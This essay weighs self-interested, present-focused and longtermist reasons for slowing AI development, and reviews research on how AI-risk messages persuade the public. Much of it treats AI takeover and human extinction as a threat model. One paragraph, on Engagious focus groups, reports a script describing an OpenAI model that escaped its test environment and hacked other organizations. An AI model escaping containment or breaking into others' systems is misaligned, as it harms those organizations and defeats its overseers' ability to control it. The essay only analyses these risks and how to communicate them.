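Some supporters of faster development deny that impartial concern clearly favours waiting. Unlike an asteroid, which might leave nothing of value behind, an AI that killed everyone might go on to build a civilization whose members could be conscious and have good lives. Someone who counts all well-being equally should care about theirs too. On this argument, the usual case for delay isn't impartial, because it favours the human species. If AI successors would be as valuable as human ones, the choice depends mostly on the interests of people alive now, who would die in a takeover but might also die waiting for better medicine.

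Showing that AI successors could have good lives is not enough for the argument, because they might instead feel nothing, or pursue aims that produce little happiness or a great deal of misery. Its supporters reply that we know equally little about whether the AIs' civilization would be better or worse than ours. But research during a delay could tell us more, and a takeover could not be undone. Someone who thinks AI successors would probably be as valuable as human ones has a weaker impartial reason to wait than Binder's model suggests, but that reason disappears only if she is fairly confident.

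None of this affects the thirty-year-old if she is purely selfish, because the AI's happiness would not benefit her once she was dead. She should care about the practical part of the argument, that a delay could kill people by postponing a cure. Supporters of speed say that governments would be inflicting this harm, as they would if they held back a surgeon by force. Their opponents reply that disease kills these people, and that slowing research merely fails to save them. This distinction may matter to a legislator, but a selfish patient has no reason to care about it, since she would die either way.

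### Would people alive today accept the gamble?

Bostrom offers a 97% risk that everyone dies only as the break-even point of his simplest model. A risk that high sounds like a reason to stop, whatever the effect on life expectancy, and his later models add reasons for caution. But launching at a high risk, such as the 19% above, can still be the best choice under those models.

He notes that the risk can also be read as the share of humanity expected to die. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years would therefore score exactly as well as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone those extra years. Almost everybody would call the first launch an atrocity. One could argue that it is worse than the second because it would create a terrible inequality between the dead and the survivors, and because deliberately killing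 people is worse than permitting a dangerous technology. Those are good moral reasons, but they don't matter to a selfish person, whose own chance of dying is 97% in both cases. And anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the second launch is worse, because if it fails there are no survivors to carry on.

Most people care about something besides their own survival. An eighty-year-old may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that younger people also love their parents and grandparents and may want an earlier launch for them, so concern for family could roughly cancel out. That reply doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which favours a later launch and has no counterpart favouring an earlier one.

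Even a weak version of that wish favours a longer wait. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity safer could wait about 20 years instead of nine. This would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%, and they would each still have more than 800 expected years of life. It is uncertain whether people would agree to this. Governments spend far more on current citizens than on later generations, but they don't ignore later generations completely, since they plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years.

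The case for hurrying also weakens if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a medical advance that would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years for a safer launch would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. He does not estimate how likely such an advance is, although the thirty-year-old needs that estimate to decide how long a wait is in her interest. Spending on ageing research could give her more reason to be patient about AI. Cryonics would also help if it works, because dying before the launch might then not be final.

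The comparison with surgery fails in one important respect, because a heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation. A launch would expose everybody to the risk at once, including children and people who are content with an ordinary lifespan. Waiting also harms people who are dying now and would take the chance, and they haven't all consented either. But waiting mostly leaves people to die when they already expected to, while a failed launch would kill billions of people who had decades left. A thirty-year-old has no reason to allow an early launch just because it would be in an eighty-year-old's interest.

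## Can the case for reducing AI risk do without future generations?

A selfish person and an impartial longtermist may disagree about how long to wait for superintelligence, but neither wants AI to kill everyone this decade. In 2022 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, argued about whether to rely on this shared interest when making the case for reducing AI risk. Many of them introduced AI risk by first arguing that people in the distant future matter as much as people today. Some proposed dropping that step, because AI might kill people who are already alive. Others replied that AI risk might not deserve to be their top priority unless future people count.

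### The danger to people alive now

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander tells readers under about fifty that AI might kill them and everyone they know. He bases his timeline on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He gives no figure for the chance that it kills everyone.

Alexander thinks longtermists and "thoughtful short-termists" rarely disagree in practice. To make them disagree, he has to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to a short-termist, while a longtermist prefers the chance to prevent the war. He points out that nobody ever gets an opportunity to lift a billion people out of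 poverty for certain.

In *Post 45*, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda (2022) says he thinks the argument needs at least a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance that an engineered or natural disease does. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He advises leaving moral philosophy out of introductory material, because each extra controversial claim gives listeners another chance to reject the argument.

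In July 2022, a 23-year-old British man writing under a pseudonym estimated his own risk of dying from AI. He combined Cotra's dates with the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that AI has a 7.9% chance of causing an existential catastrophe once it is generally intelligent. On these figures, he had a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within thirty years and a 5.3% chance of dying from natural causes. So if he died in that time, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause.

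The 41% is a poor guide to how much he should worry. As a commenter told him, someone who dies young is also unusually likely to have been hit by a bus, which is no reason to worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's disease. The 3.7% is more useful. If AI would shorten his life by about forty years, a 3.7% risk means an expected loss of about a year and a half. Even that figure assumes every existential catastrophe would kill him. He agreed that the danger probably didn't justify working on AI safety for selfish reasons, because one person can do little about it.

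Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, argues that most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, so arguments about later centuries won't move them. He gives no probability of disaster, but his advice depends on AI arriving soon. In his experience, people who say that AI wouldn't kill anyone often turn out to believe that it won't become powerful in their lifetimes. He therefore recommends discussing when AI will become powerful before discussing whether it is dangerous. His evidence is his own conversations and the way politics and the economy work, and it concerns what people respond to rather than whether they are right to ignore the future.

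### Attention and public money

A 1% chance of extinction is easily enough to justify attention, even without counting anyone unborn. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths. Nanda compares the risk with those of planes and bridges, which people demand be far below 0.1%. Someone who rejects his conclusion has to dispute the probability or claim that nothing can reduce the risk.

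Leaving out future people avoids a dispute in moral philosophy, but it makes the case depend more on estimates of AI risk, which experts dispute. A commenter on Alexander's post notes that a longtermist would still rank AI among the most important problems if its risk over the next thirty years were only one in a thousand. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year could not be nearly as sure. The commenter adds that arguments for a much higher probability are fragile, and that his own estimate rests on a feeling formed over years of work.

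The case for more public funding also need not rely on future generations, since a cheap programme passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on the estimates above. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government should not use the longtermist argument to set its policy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters have not agreed to make those sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley would add to the ordinary calculation only what citizens are willing to pay for future generations.

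It is much easier for a safety project to pass a government's test than to be the best use of an altruist's next dollar. American agencies will spend millions of dollars to prevent one death, while a charity that distributes malaria nets can do it for about $4,500. A project that saves a life for $1 million is therefore good value for the US government but a poor choice for a donor who could buy nets.

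### The next dollar

The forecaster Eli Lifland made that comparison in August 2022. He took an older estimate that an extra $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%, and assumed the spending would last thirty years. He also assumed a 10% risk, so a 1% cut would lower it by a tenth of a percentage point. The $3 billion would then save eight million existing people in expectation, at $375 each.

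That is twelve times better than malaria nets, and slightly better than Lifland's rough figure for improving the lives of farmed animals, equivalent to $450 per human life. But he treated the options as roughly equal, because he thought estimates this uncertain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. He argued that giving existential risk a clear priority might require caring about future people. He was also suspicious of a recommendation that stayed the same whether or not one counted trillions of people.

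The result depends on the cost of lowering the risk by one more percentage point. The table applies several estimates, first to the eight billion people alive today and then to Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figure of 100 trillion future people. All but one of the estimates concern AI or existential risk in general.

| Source of the estimate | Cost of one percentage point | Cost per existing life saved | Cost per future life saved |
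|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's hopeful figure for the first point | $10 billion | $125 | 1 cent |
| Lifland's figure for AI | $30 billion | $375 | 3 cents |
| Todd's figure for the next point | $100 billion | $1,250 | 10 cents |
| Greaves and MacAskill's guess for AI | $1 trillion | $12,500 | $1 |
| A cautious figure for pandemics, used by Lifland | $8.3 trillion | $104,000 | $8 |

An altruist who counts only existing people should choose malaria nets over AI safety if reducing the risk by one percentage point costs more than about $360 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's guess at the effect of AI safety spending, which they describe as a minimum, implies that she should choose the nets, though it also makes AI safety look extraordinarily good to a longtermist. Alexander thinks the comparison is less close. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about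 $30 million at the prices of good charities, and says that $30 million could probably buy a much larger chance. Lifland replied that this was far from obvious, because the same rate works out to $3 billion for a hundredth of a percentage point.

The figures for existing lives also overstate the value of preventing distant disasters. If a catastrophe comes in sixty years, many people alive today will already have died and most of the rest will be old. A child saved from malaria this year may live for another seventy years. Counting years of life instead of lives therefore favours malaria nets, unless the catastrophe is close or medicine is about to extend life greatly.

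Costs also rise as the easiest work gets done. Todd expected people to spend tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the following decades, by which point an extra dollar would probably do a tenth to a hundredth as much good as a dollar from the first billion. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, consider the common assumption that the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending. Each doubling of the total then buys the same improvement, so the value of the next dollar halves whenever spending doubles. If a dollar spent on AI safety starts out doing twelve times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria nets, it loses that advantage once spending on AI safety has grown twelvefold.

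Greaves and Tarsney use the assumption to ask how much of the world's income should go to reducing existential risk. They suppose that the world now spends 0.001% of its income this way, about $1 billion a year, and compare the next dollar spent on it with a dollar given to people living on $500 a year. If the dollar spent on existential risk does ten times as much good, the best share is about 0.25% of world income. If it does ten thousand times as much good, the best share is about 71%. They think longtermists' views of this ratio range from ten or less to ten thousand or more. An altruist who starts with a ratio of ten would want a large increase in spending on existential risk, but would then favor other causes.

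### Seventy years or seven hundred

Thornley gives an example in which the next unit of safety is extremely expensive. You can give $4,500 to the Against Malaria Foundation and save a child who will live for another seventy good years, or give it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If humanity survives, there will be a hundred quadrillion future lives of seventy years each, so the second gift adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years of life.

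Someone with a person-affecting view can favor helping the child, even though the second gift adds 700 years rather than seventy. The child exists now and will lose seventy years without help, while nearly all of the 700 years would go to people who may never exist. On this view, no one misses out if those people are never born. The second gift adds about 17 minutes of life in total for the eight billion people alive today, assuming that each has forty years left.

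So an altruist towards existing people should save the child in Thornley's example. But on Lifland's estimate for AI, the same $4,500 would save twelve existing people in expectation, so the case for reducing AI risk would not need to appeal to future people. The two altruists disagree most when the chance of success per dollar is very small and the future is very large.

Thornley rejects person-affecting views, but he says that rejecting them does not commit anyone to giving to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A donor might give future lives full weight but refuse to act on a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance, or think she owes more to a child she is almost certain to save.

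An altruist can give future people some weight without letting them outweigh everything else. Todd thought reducing existential risk would likely be an altruist's top priority if she valued future generations at least ten to a hundred times as much as the present one. The pseudonymous Briton thought two to ten times might be enough. Either weighting would be a substantial commitment to future people, but far smaller than counting each of 100 trillion lives in full.

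### Where the recommendations differ

People who agree that AI risk is serious may still want to do different things about it. The table compares them, leaving aside radical life extension except where noted.

| | Self-interested individual | Altruist towards existing people | Impartial longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction this decade | Wants governments to prevent it, but has little reason to pay herself | Should help prevent it if that saves more lives than other causes would | Should treat preventing it as a top priority, even at high cost |
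| A fifty-year delay that makes superintelligence much safer | Usually prefers a shorter delay, especially if she is old | Usually prefers a shorter delay, because most people alive today would die first | Should usually accept it |
| Harms that begin after 2150 | Has no stake unless she expects to live that long | Has almost no reason to prevent them | Should count them in full |
| Recovery after a collapse | Wants to survive and live comfortably herself | Should help the survivors, but values rebuilding only within their lifetimes | Should give great weight to rebuilding |
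| A lasting tyranny | Fears only the years she would spend under it | Should count only the years that existing people would spend under it | Should count every generation |

A delay looks even worse to someone who cares only about the next few years. Herd says many people who worry about AI expect faster development to produce a better world within a few years, but also expect humanity to die out or become obsolete soon after.

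Protecting people alive today for the rest of their lives isn't enough to prevent harms after 2150. A commenter on Alexander's post notes that longtermists want to lower existential risk permanently, while a thoughtful short-termist needs it to stay low only during her lifetime. A treaty that prevented an engineered pandemic until 2130 and then collapsed would give the short-termist nearly everything she wanted, but a longtermist would gain only a delay, which she might use to find something better.

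The two altruists also disagree about how much it matters whether the last survivors of a disaster live. If a pandemic kills 81% of people instead of 80%, another 80 million die. The same number of extra people die if it kills 100% instead of 99%, so an altruist who counts only existing people considers these two changes equally bad. A longtermist thinks the second is much worse, because it leaves nobody to rebuild.

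Suppose a refuge could keep 10,000 people alive through a pandemic that killed everyone else, and their descendants would then rebuild civilization. If the chance that anyone will need it is one in a thousand, the refuge saves ten existing people in expectation. A longtermist who expects 100 trillion future people would count 100 billion lives saved in expectation. Other preparations for a collapse appeal both to longtermists and to people who care only about those alive today. A way of growing food during a nuclear winter, for instance, could keep billions of existing people from starving and help civilization recover.

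The difference between killing most people and killing everyone matters less for AI than for pandemics, because an AI that killed most people might well go on to kill the rest. Nanda, who is sympathetic to person-affecting views, says he doesn't care much whether a disaster kills everyone or only destroys civilization, though he admits that the distinction matters a lot to a longtermist.

A tyranny could be permanent without killing anyone. Replying to Alexander, MacAskill warns that people might succeed in making AI do what they want and then use it to make bad values permanent. He thinks much of the future's expected value could be lost that way. Suppose such a regime took power in 2060 and lasted a thousand years. The thirty-year-old would live under it for about sixteen of those years. If it took power in 2100, after her death, she would have no selfish reason to resist it, and "AI could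 kill you" would not explain why anyone should.

The term "existential risk" covers such a tyranny, because it includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. Using the term therefore keeps future generations in the argument, although some people who prefer it to "longtermism" think it removes them. The argument leaves them out only if it rests on the narrower claim that AI may soon kill everyone.

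Alexander mentions two other projects that longtermists might favour more than short-termists would: slightly raising economic growth and gradually improving moral values. An extra 0.01% of growth a year would make people only about 0.5% richer after fifty years, but about 10% richer after a thousand. In his experience, longtermists rarely work on either project for its distant effects, because they expect AI to transform the world within a century.

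Greaves and Tarsney say that discussions like Alexander's and Nanda's often assume that reducing risks from technology is the only or the most important way to improve the far future. If it is, they think "existential risk" would be a more informative name for the cause than "longtermism". But they find at least two other projects plausible. One is to invest money for altruists to spend centuries from now, and the other is to help people settle space. Neither would appeal much to an altruist who counts only people alive today.

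### Using reasons that are not one's own

A longtermist can honestly tell a selfish listener that AI might kill him. This appeal becomes a problem when she uses it to support a commitment it doesn't justify, or when she relies on the premise that only present people matter, which she rejects.

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill warns against promoting a means instead of the goal behind it, because people can follow the recommendation and lose sight of its purpose. People persuaded to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because producing the same amount of meat takes many more chickens. He also cites environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s and left their movement hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy.

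Support for AI safety could go wrong in the same way. If AI progress slowed and the danger to people alive today receded, those who had joined to save their own lives would have little reason to stay, though longtermists would still want to prepare for the danger's return. MacAskill also fears that some people, once persuaded that AI will be enormously powerful, will see how much they could gain from it and demand that companies build it faster.

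The pseudonymous calculation shows how easily that could happen. A young man who accepts it believes he has a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within thirty years, but he is certain to die of something else eventually if medicine does not improve. If he thinks advanced AI could cure ageing, the self-interest that made him worry about AI also gives him a reason to want it sooner. A campaigner who used the calculation to seek his support for a fifty-year delay would have led him to oppose it.

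An appeal to future generations could lose support too. Many people don't care much about the distant future, and those who accept the philosophical argument may change their minds. If AI becomes visibly more dangerous, the appeal to self-interest will grow stronger. MacAskill recommends promoting both ideas and seeing which catches on, though he prefers longtermism because he is more confident that it will still seem true in ten years.

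Listeners may also feel misled. Commenting on Lifland's comparison, Alexander said that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not decide by such calculations. But he added that his own longtermism, such as it was, came from thinking that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland answered that arguing only from near-term deaths seemed somewhat dishonest, because it was so unclear whether those deaths alone justified the priority. He thought it would be less dishonest if the speaker also said that extinction would be extra bad. Alexander's original post had left that reason out, and it may explain much of why someone would put AI risk first rather than just care about it.

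The charge of dishonesty has a good reply. A doctor may urge a patient to get vaccinated for his own protection, though she mainly wants to protect the rest of the town. If the vaccine does protect him, she has sincerely given him a sound reason, and she doesn't have to tell him all her motives. Nanda's stated reason is also his own, since he gives priority to people alive today and doesn't consider himself a longtermist.

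The doctor's defence would fail if the vaccine were bad for the patient and good only for the town, because the patient would then have been deceived about what he was being asked to do. A longtermist who uses the personal argument should therefore ask whether her listener would still agree if he knew her other reasons and what followed from them. A voter who supports safety tests for AI because he doesn't want to die would probably still agree. He might not if the campaign's real aim were to delay AI for longer than he has left to live.

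Telling a young engineer to give up a well-paid career because AI might kill her fails the same test. The danger may be real, but her work would hardly reduce it, so she would be making a sacrifice for other people while believing it was for herself. Lifland thought honesty mattered most with people like her, whom effective altruists want to spend their working lives on the problem. He was less sure how much explanation donors needed, and less sure still about policymakers. He advised starting with the near-term risk, then saying openly that part of the reason for giving it such priority is the long future humanity could have if it survives.

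## Which appeal persuades people, self-interest or concern for others?

The advocates who argued in 2022 about how to present AI risk had little evidence beyond their own conversations. Researchers have since tested messages about AI on the public, but no published experiment seems to have compared danger to listeners, danger to their children and the loss of future generations as reasons to act on AI risk. The closest tests compare messages about extinction with messages about more ordinary harms, so most of the evidence on self-interest and altruism is indirect and comes from research on other topics.

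### Messages about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw fifteen random sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last.

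This result is bad news for anyone whose main message is that AI could kill everyone, but it doesn't show whether selfish appeals work better than unselfish ones, because extinction threatens the listener, her children and later generations, and none of the six themes was about future generations alone. The result also rests on three messages per theme, so the wording of a single message can affect a theme's average. One mental-health message ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme.

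Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of their own death and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. If they are right about reminders of death, the message "AI could kill you" may fail because it is so personal. They took both explanations from research on other subjects, though, and acknowledge that nobody has tested either one on AI.

People over 65 with adult children were among those who responded most strongly to an appeal about jobs. Most people that age have retired, so they were probably thinking of somebody else's job, even though the appeal looks self-interested. Messages about children also ranked second among people who had none. Focus groups suggested that workers who fear for their own jobs rarely turn to politics, because they think it is up to them to retrain. That makes sense for a selfish worker, since retraining helps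 her whatever other people do.

In a British trial described in the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI in March 2026 and measured how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness (not a percentage of people), environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Concern for other people, especially those whom participants felt responsible for, and the sense that the harm was already happening also predicted it.

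In both tests, the harms that persuaded people are already happening. Extinction may be less persuasive because it seems distant or hard to believe. Disbelief is common. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up a survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. The most common reason people gave for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. People who think there is no danger have no reason to act on it, either for themselves or for others.

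Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The July 2026 script cited warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible. Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no figures. It had also rewritten other parts of the script, so the incident may not account for all of the change.

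The same groups were not very worried by the claim that AI is making people dumber, because those who used AI didn't think it was happening to them, but they did worry about its effect on children. They also disbelieved many of the promises that AI would greatly improve health and lengthen life. MacAskill had feared that people who came to see AI as powerful would demand it sooner for their own benefit, but these groups showed little sign of that.

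Talking about catastrophe does not seem to draw attention away from present harms. In three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, summarized by Neuroscience News, 10,800 people saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which was much higher to begin with.

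### Making a distant danger personal

An appeal to self-interest has to make people feel that the danger concerns them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this using two dangers unrelated to AI: cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). One group described their circumstances to an AI system, which helped them write a story about how the problem would affect their own lives. In the science funding story, the participant has to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government has cut training grants. A second group read an expert's story on the same subject, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

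The table shows how much more the personal story changed people's answers than each alternative did, in standard deviations.

| | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| How close science cuts felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| How close satellite attacks felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

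Writing a personal story reliably made the danger feel closer, but the satellite study was the only one where it clearly changed what people supported. In the science study, it changed the views of people who knew little about the subject and had almost no effect on the rest. The personal stories and the expert's differed in more than whether they were about oneself or others. People wrote the personal stories but read the expert's, and the expert's story about science was a hopeful one about a girl whose cancer was cured.

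### How bad people think extinction is

Longtermists think extinction is far worse than a disaster with survivors. To illustrate this, Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the war with survivors.

In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied whether ordinary people think extinction would be uniquely bad, using 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. The Psychologist reports that nearly 80% of 183 Americans thought extinction would be bad, and that they strongly agreed we have a moral obligation to prevent it. But most of the 1,251 members of the British public who were given variations on Parfit's example did not see extinction as uniquely bad. They were more likely to when the question made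 them think about its long-term consequences. Participants also judged extinction uniquely bad if it would prevent a utopian future.

According to Schubert and colleagues, people usually focus on the death and suffering a catastrophe would cause. This is concern for others, but only for people alive at the time. An advocate who leaves out future generations therefore appeals to a concern most listeners already have. She also omits a reason many of them would accept if she explained it, though survey participants can agree that extinction is uniquely bad without giving anything up.

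### Do selfish reasons weaken unselfish ones?

MacAskill worried that people who support a cause for selfish reasons won't support its real aim. Environmental campaigners face the same problem when they advertise green behaviour as a way to save money. In *Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour*, Evans, Maio and colleagues (2012) gave people reasons for car-sharing and then checked whether they recycled.

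*Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour* reports two experiments. People who had read about the environmental benefits of car-sharing recycled more than a control group, while those who had read that car-sharing saves money recycled about as much as the control group. In the second experiment, people who had read both reasons did not recycle more than the control group either.

In these experiments, adding self-interest removed a benefit that the environmental reason had when it stood alone, though nobody recycled less than the control group because of it. Cardiff University quotes the researchers' explanation that thinking about values beyond oneself encourages other unselfish acts, while thinking about one's own gain does not. If the same is true of AI, a voter who backs safety tests to save her own life may be no more willing to pay for a refuge that only later generations would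 need. Adding "and it could kill you" to an appeal on behalf of future people might also weaken the appeal's wider effect. But recycling is a small, familiar act, and nobody has repeated the experiment with AI risk.

Mixing motives can also harm a person's reputation. People think worse of an act done partly for profit and partly for charity than of one done purely for profit. *Tainted altruism* reports that this result held up in a replication with 501 Americans. The result concerns how people judge whoever is acting, so it is more relevant to an AI company that advertises its concern for humanity than to the wording of a campaign.

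### Legacy

A wish to be remembered well is partly selfish, but only people who live later can fulfil it. It could therefore motivate someone to protect those people even if Scheffler is wrong that a person's projects depend on having successors. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) randomly divided 312 Americans into two groups. One group spent about six and a half minutes writing about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, and the other wrote nothing. Both then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity.

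| | No essay | Legacy essay |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change and one's responsibility for it (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.39 |
| Intention to act in environmentally friendly ways (1 to 6) | 2.73 | 3.05 |
| Share who donated | 61% | 70% |
| Average donation | $2.31 | $3.34 |

These effects are small to moderate, between 0.23 and 0.36 standard deviations. They may not come from a concern for reputation, because the instructions also asked people to think about how they would help future generations, for instance by teaching them skills. The control group did no writing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of concern for reputation from the effect of kindness or of writing any thoughtful essay.

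Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) list several later studies in which thinking about one's legacy also increased environmental concern or action. They describe the evidence as more mixed for a related motive, a sense of responsibility to future generations.

In a larger experiment, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or one of two AI-written letters, one from an unnamed person in the future and the other seemingly from their own future child. Comparing the two letters is the nearest thing to a direct contrast between one's own children and future people in general. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. With roughly 550 people in each group, the experiment should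 easily have detected an effect on donations as large as the one Zaval and colleagues found.

A sense of control may matter more than whose future is at stake. In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues found signs that thinking about their legacy changes people's behaviour only when they feel they have some control over what happens. Anyone can plant a tree or recycle a bottle, but one person can do almost nothing about superintelligence, so a legacy appeal about it could easily fail.

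### How selfish people think others are

Some advocates appeal to self-interest because they assume nothing else works on most people. In 1998, the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner argued that people overestimate how much self-interest drives others. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Brick, Fillon and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of Miller and Ratner's studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons, and both results held up.

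*Self-interest Is Overestimated* describes two studies that compared the actual effects of self-interest with people's guesses about them. People overestimated how much payment affects others' willingness to give blood, by 0.59 standard deviations in one country and 0.57 in the other. They also overestimated how much being a smoker affects a person's views on smoking policy, by 0.75 and 0.84. People who cared more about others' needs made the same mistake.

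The blood study measured what people said they would do, so part of the gap could come from people exaggerating their generosity. That explanation is less convincing for smoking policy, because smokers have no obvious reason to hide a selfish view.

An advocate who thinks voters will support AI safety only to save themselves is making the same kind of guess, and she is probably also overestimating how selfish people are. She may drop an appeal to other people's lives that would have worked. The mistake could also discourage cooperation, because someone who would contribute if others did will hold back if she wrongly expects them all to be selfish. This doesn't show that unselfish appeals work better than selfish ones, since people can be less selfish than others assume and still be fairly selfish.

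### From concern to costly action

Most of these studies measured opinions or acts that required little money or effort. In the legacy experiment, participants pledged part of a $10 prize that they would receive only if they won a lottery. If there was one winner among the 312 participants, a promise to give $3.34 cost each of them about a cent on average. Signing a petition takes a minute. None of the experiments tested whether people would give up a tenth of their income, and an appeal that gets people to sign a petition may not get them to make a sacrifice that large.

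*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares two public campaigns to show how little extinction moves people. The largest protest the campaign group PauseAI had held, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because marching takes far more effort than signing. The town's residents were also opposing a nearby project that they could stop, and they succeeded in stopping it.

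Politicians may respond to different reasons from the public. According to the same post, three people at the campaign group ControlAI used the danger of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Nobody tried another argument on a comparable group, so the personal meetings may have mattered more than the argument. A public statement is also less risky for a politician than a vote against her party. A politician who mainly wants to be re-elected might not need the extinction argument, because the participants in Engagious's first round supported all six policies described to them whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

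We can learn even less from the experiments about AI developers. Unlike most survey participants, developers already know the arguments about extinction, and many have salaries and shares that depend on continuing their work. A message that shifts the public's questionnaire answers by a third of a standard deviation may not affect an engineer's decision about whether to leave a well-paid job, or a company's decision about whether to delay a product while its rivals release theirs.

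## Is it rational to care only about yourself?

Whether an engineer has good reason to leave a well-paid job on a risky AI project is a separate question from whether a message would persuade her to leave. Leaving would cost her a lot of money and hardly make her safer, so according to rational egoism she should stay. She has reason to leave only if other people's lives give her reasons that don't depend on her own good.

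### Sidgwick's two answers

Sidgwick thought a person could reasonably take as her final aim either her own greatest happiness or the greatest happiness of everyone, counting her own as no more important than a stranger's. He could not show that either aim was mistaken or that one ranked above the other. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) write in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that he ended *The Methods of Ethics* in despair over it.

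Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, quotes Sidgwick's case for egoism, which rests on the claim that the distinction between one person and another is "real and fundamental". A woman who pays for her own dental treatment loses money but gains healthy teeth. If she pays for a stranger's treatment, his comfort doesn't make up for her loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes a common view that this difference matters morally. On that view, accepting a loss for a larger gain is fine within one life, but doing so across several lives ignores that people are separate.

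An egoist can argue that she has only one life, and if it goes badly, no amount of happiness in the year 3000 will compensate her. That explains why a sacrifice for others is a real loss and why anyone who asks for one should have to justify it. But it doesn't show that she may ignore other people's losses, since a stranger also has only one life.

Suppose our thirty-year-old can spend $4,500 on a holiday or on malaria nets that will save a child. On Sidgwick's view, both choices are reasonable. This view is less moderate than it sounds, because if nothing ranks the two aims, the holiday would be just as reasonable even if the money could save a million children.

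Parfit noted that Christian writers did not have this problem because, if wrongdoers go to Hell, acting wrongly is also bad for them. Without that assurance, people have to compare the two kinds of reason. He conceded that there may be no neutral scale for this, but thought arguments could still defeat the egoist's claim.

### A sacrifice that seems rational

In Parfit's simplest example, he chooses a painful death to save several other people. He knows all the facts and is thinking clearly. If he let them die, he would feel no remorse, and the rest of his life would be well worth living. The choice is therefore bad for him, so rational egoism implies that it is irrational, but it is hard to see what mistake he has made.

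Some people sacrifice their own good for a project rather than for other people. A composer may ruin her health to finish a symphony because she cares more about the music than about how well her life goes. Parfit thinks that wanting to create something beautiful, or to make an important discovery, is no less rational than wanting one's own good. An egoist might say that the symphony is part of the composer's own good. Chappell replies that the composer could still reasonably care about the symphony far more than its contribution to her well-being alone would justify.

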